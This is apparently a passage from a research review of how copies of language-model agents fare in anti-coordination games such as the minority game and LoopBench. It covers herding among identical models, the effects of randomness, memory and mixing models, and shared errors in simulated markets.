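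At most five of 11 players can win, so the best possible average is −0.09 per round. Coin tosses average −0.25. The agents earned:

| Pro agents of 11 | Average for Pro | Average for Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | |

Flash-Lite did about as well as choosing by coin flip. A single Pro agent did better than the rest of its group, two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did much worse than the cheaper agents around them. A group made up only of Pro agents did worse than choosing by coin flip.

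Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which, after any given history, a Flash-Lite agent picks one particular side with probability 0.54 and a Pro agent picks the opposite side with probability 0.74. They estimated these probabilities from the groups with no Pro agent and with one, respectively. On average, each Flash-Lite agent then adds 0.08 to the total on its side, and each Pro agent adds 0.47 to the other. One Pro agent is outweighed by ten Flash-Lite agents, 0.47 to 0.78, so its side tends to be the smaller one and wins. Two Pro agents outweigh nine Flash-Lite agents, 0.95 to 0.70, so their side tends to be the larger one and loses. The effect is stronger with six Pro agents, and they lose more the more reliably they follow their shared rule.

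The agents would do better to split between the two sides, and in theory they could then keep a small advantage as long as there were fewer than 11 of them. But the results for two, three and six agents are all close to what the model predicts for agents that move together, so they did not split.

The experiment is small, with two or three runs for each row, so the advantage of a single Pro agent could be luck. It is also unclear whether Pro worked out which way the others leaned. Its choices opposed the lean only 54 per cent of the time, and the model predicts almost the same loss for six agents that share any rule, even one that ignores the others, because six agents that choose alike are a majority of the 11 whichever side they pick.

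### What keeps copies apart

Choosing at random is the obvious way for copies of a model to avoid giving the same answer, but they have to be made to do it. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, copies matched 12 per cent of the time, down from 26 per cent when the same models were only rewarded for differing. That is still three times the rate for people, and the models' "random" choices were not evenly spread. A higher temperature also made copies differ more often, though never as often as people, and made them worse at matching when matching was the aim.

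The amount of randomness matters as much as its presence. In some of their runs, Mori and Johnson reversed 15 per cent of the agents' decisions at random. With such reversals, three agents that would otherwise always request a resource that can serve only one would overload it in 94 per cent of rounds rather than in every round. If each instead requested it with a probability of one third, they would overload it in 26 per cent. In the minority game, the right amount of randomness depends on how many other agents use the same model. By the formula of Chong and colleagues, two Pro agents among 11 would have to replace roughly a quarter of their choices with coin tosses to stop outweighing the others. Three would have to replace over half, and six about 86 per cent, which would leave only about 14 per cent of their choices to the better model's judgement.

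Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number in each round, to use or ignore. Two Pro agents then made almost unrelated choices, and six became less alike, but three did not change. The advantage never came back, and the single Pro agent lost its own. Few choices seem to have followed the number. Pro agents' choices matched a simple rule, choosing one side whenever the number was below one half, 58 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50. An operator who wants a random choice would do better to have ordinary software draw it and act on it. Mori and Johnson similarly propose that the language model do the planning and a random rule make the final decision.

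Agents can use labels instead of randomness to coordinate. In a few trials on the ring of three in *LoopBench*, GPT-5.1 wrote itself a rule that if everyone kept choosing the same colour, the agent with the smallest identity number should switch and the others should stay. On a triangle, each agent can see both other numbers, so exactly one switches and the problem is solved. The rule would work less well on a longer ring, where agents see only two neighbours. If the numbers run in order around a ring of 11, only agent 1 has a smaller number than both its neighbours, and its switch removes just two of the 11 conflicts. The agents would need another rule to remove more.

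Memory helps if it makes agents different. The notes in *LoopBench* and the memories in the bar on a grid were private, and the agents became more different as these records accumulated. In the minority game, every agent saw the same list of winning sides, which could cue them all to move together. Each agent also saw its own record, but that was not enough to make the Pro agents act differently from one another. Ilami and Heydari's results only partly fit this pattern. Their agents earned less when everyone could see everything than when there were no links, but agents in the two tight groups earned even less, although they saw less than agents who could see everything. No experiment has compared private with shared memory while keeping the rest of the game the same.

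Parsaee and colleagues put the final notes of successful o3 agents into the prompts of o3-mini, which had always failed on the triangle. It then succeeded in two of three trials. In the experiment of Ballestero and colleagues, telling models that they faced exact copies of themselves had much less effect. The models wrote more about randomising, but their agreement rate fell by only two percentage points. Giving them the biographies of different people made them somewhat more varied, though still less varied than real people.

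Mixing models had the largest effect of any change to the players. When they should have differed, two different models gave the same answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for copies of the same model. That advantage may shrink as models improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 share-trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value, and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more alike their remaining choices tended to be, and sharing a maker made no clear difference.

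This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Seven models give 21 pairs, and since each model appears in six of them, the pairs are not independent. The remaining part of the trades may also include sensible reactions to the same analysts' opinions.

Similarity among agents is not always harmful. In a simulated market, the price came closer to the true value as Ross and colleagues replaced more traders with copies of a language model. But when every agent read the same false commentary, the average error was five to seven times as large as with purely random traders. This is not an anti-coordination game, because the market did not reward agents for being different, but it does show how far a shared mistake can spread when the agents who might correct it are copies of the same model.

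### Do newer models do better?

Stronger models did better at some of these tasks and worse at others. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded models for choosing differently from a copy of themselves, GPT-4o matched its copy 39 per cent of the time and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score in *AgentsNet*. In *LoopBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 all found the best state on the triangle. But the stronger models did worse in the two crowding games with only two options and no messages.

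The difference probably comes from what the agents had to work with. Messages, private notes, identity numbers and a long list of possible answers all give a clever agent a way to act differently from its copies. With two options and a public history, cleverness mostly makes an agent and its copies better at following the same rule.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in the anti-coordination games described here, and it played at low reasoning effort with a limit of three sentences of thought. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are newer than any of the models in these games, so the success rates in *AgentsNet*, which date from spring 2025, are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

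Two copies of a model that face a single yes-or-no choice with the same prompt, no labels and no shared signal will choose alike at least half the time, however capable the model is. Repeated games can overcome this limit because the first round gives the players different histories. In the minority game, for example, winners could stay on their side while each loser switches with a small probability. After a split of eight to three, losers would gradually switch sides until the split was six to five. Then only an occasional switch by a loser would disturb it. The agents in Chong and colleagues' experiment had the information this rule needs, since each saw its own past choices and results. Researchers could test whether the herding came from a lack of ability or from the game's setup by giving the rule to a newer model and, separately, seeing whether the model finds it unaided.
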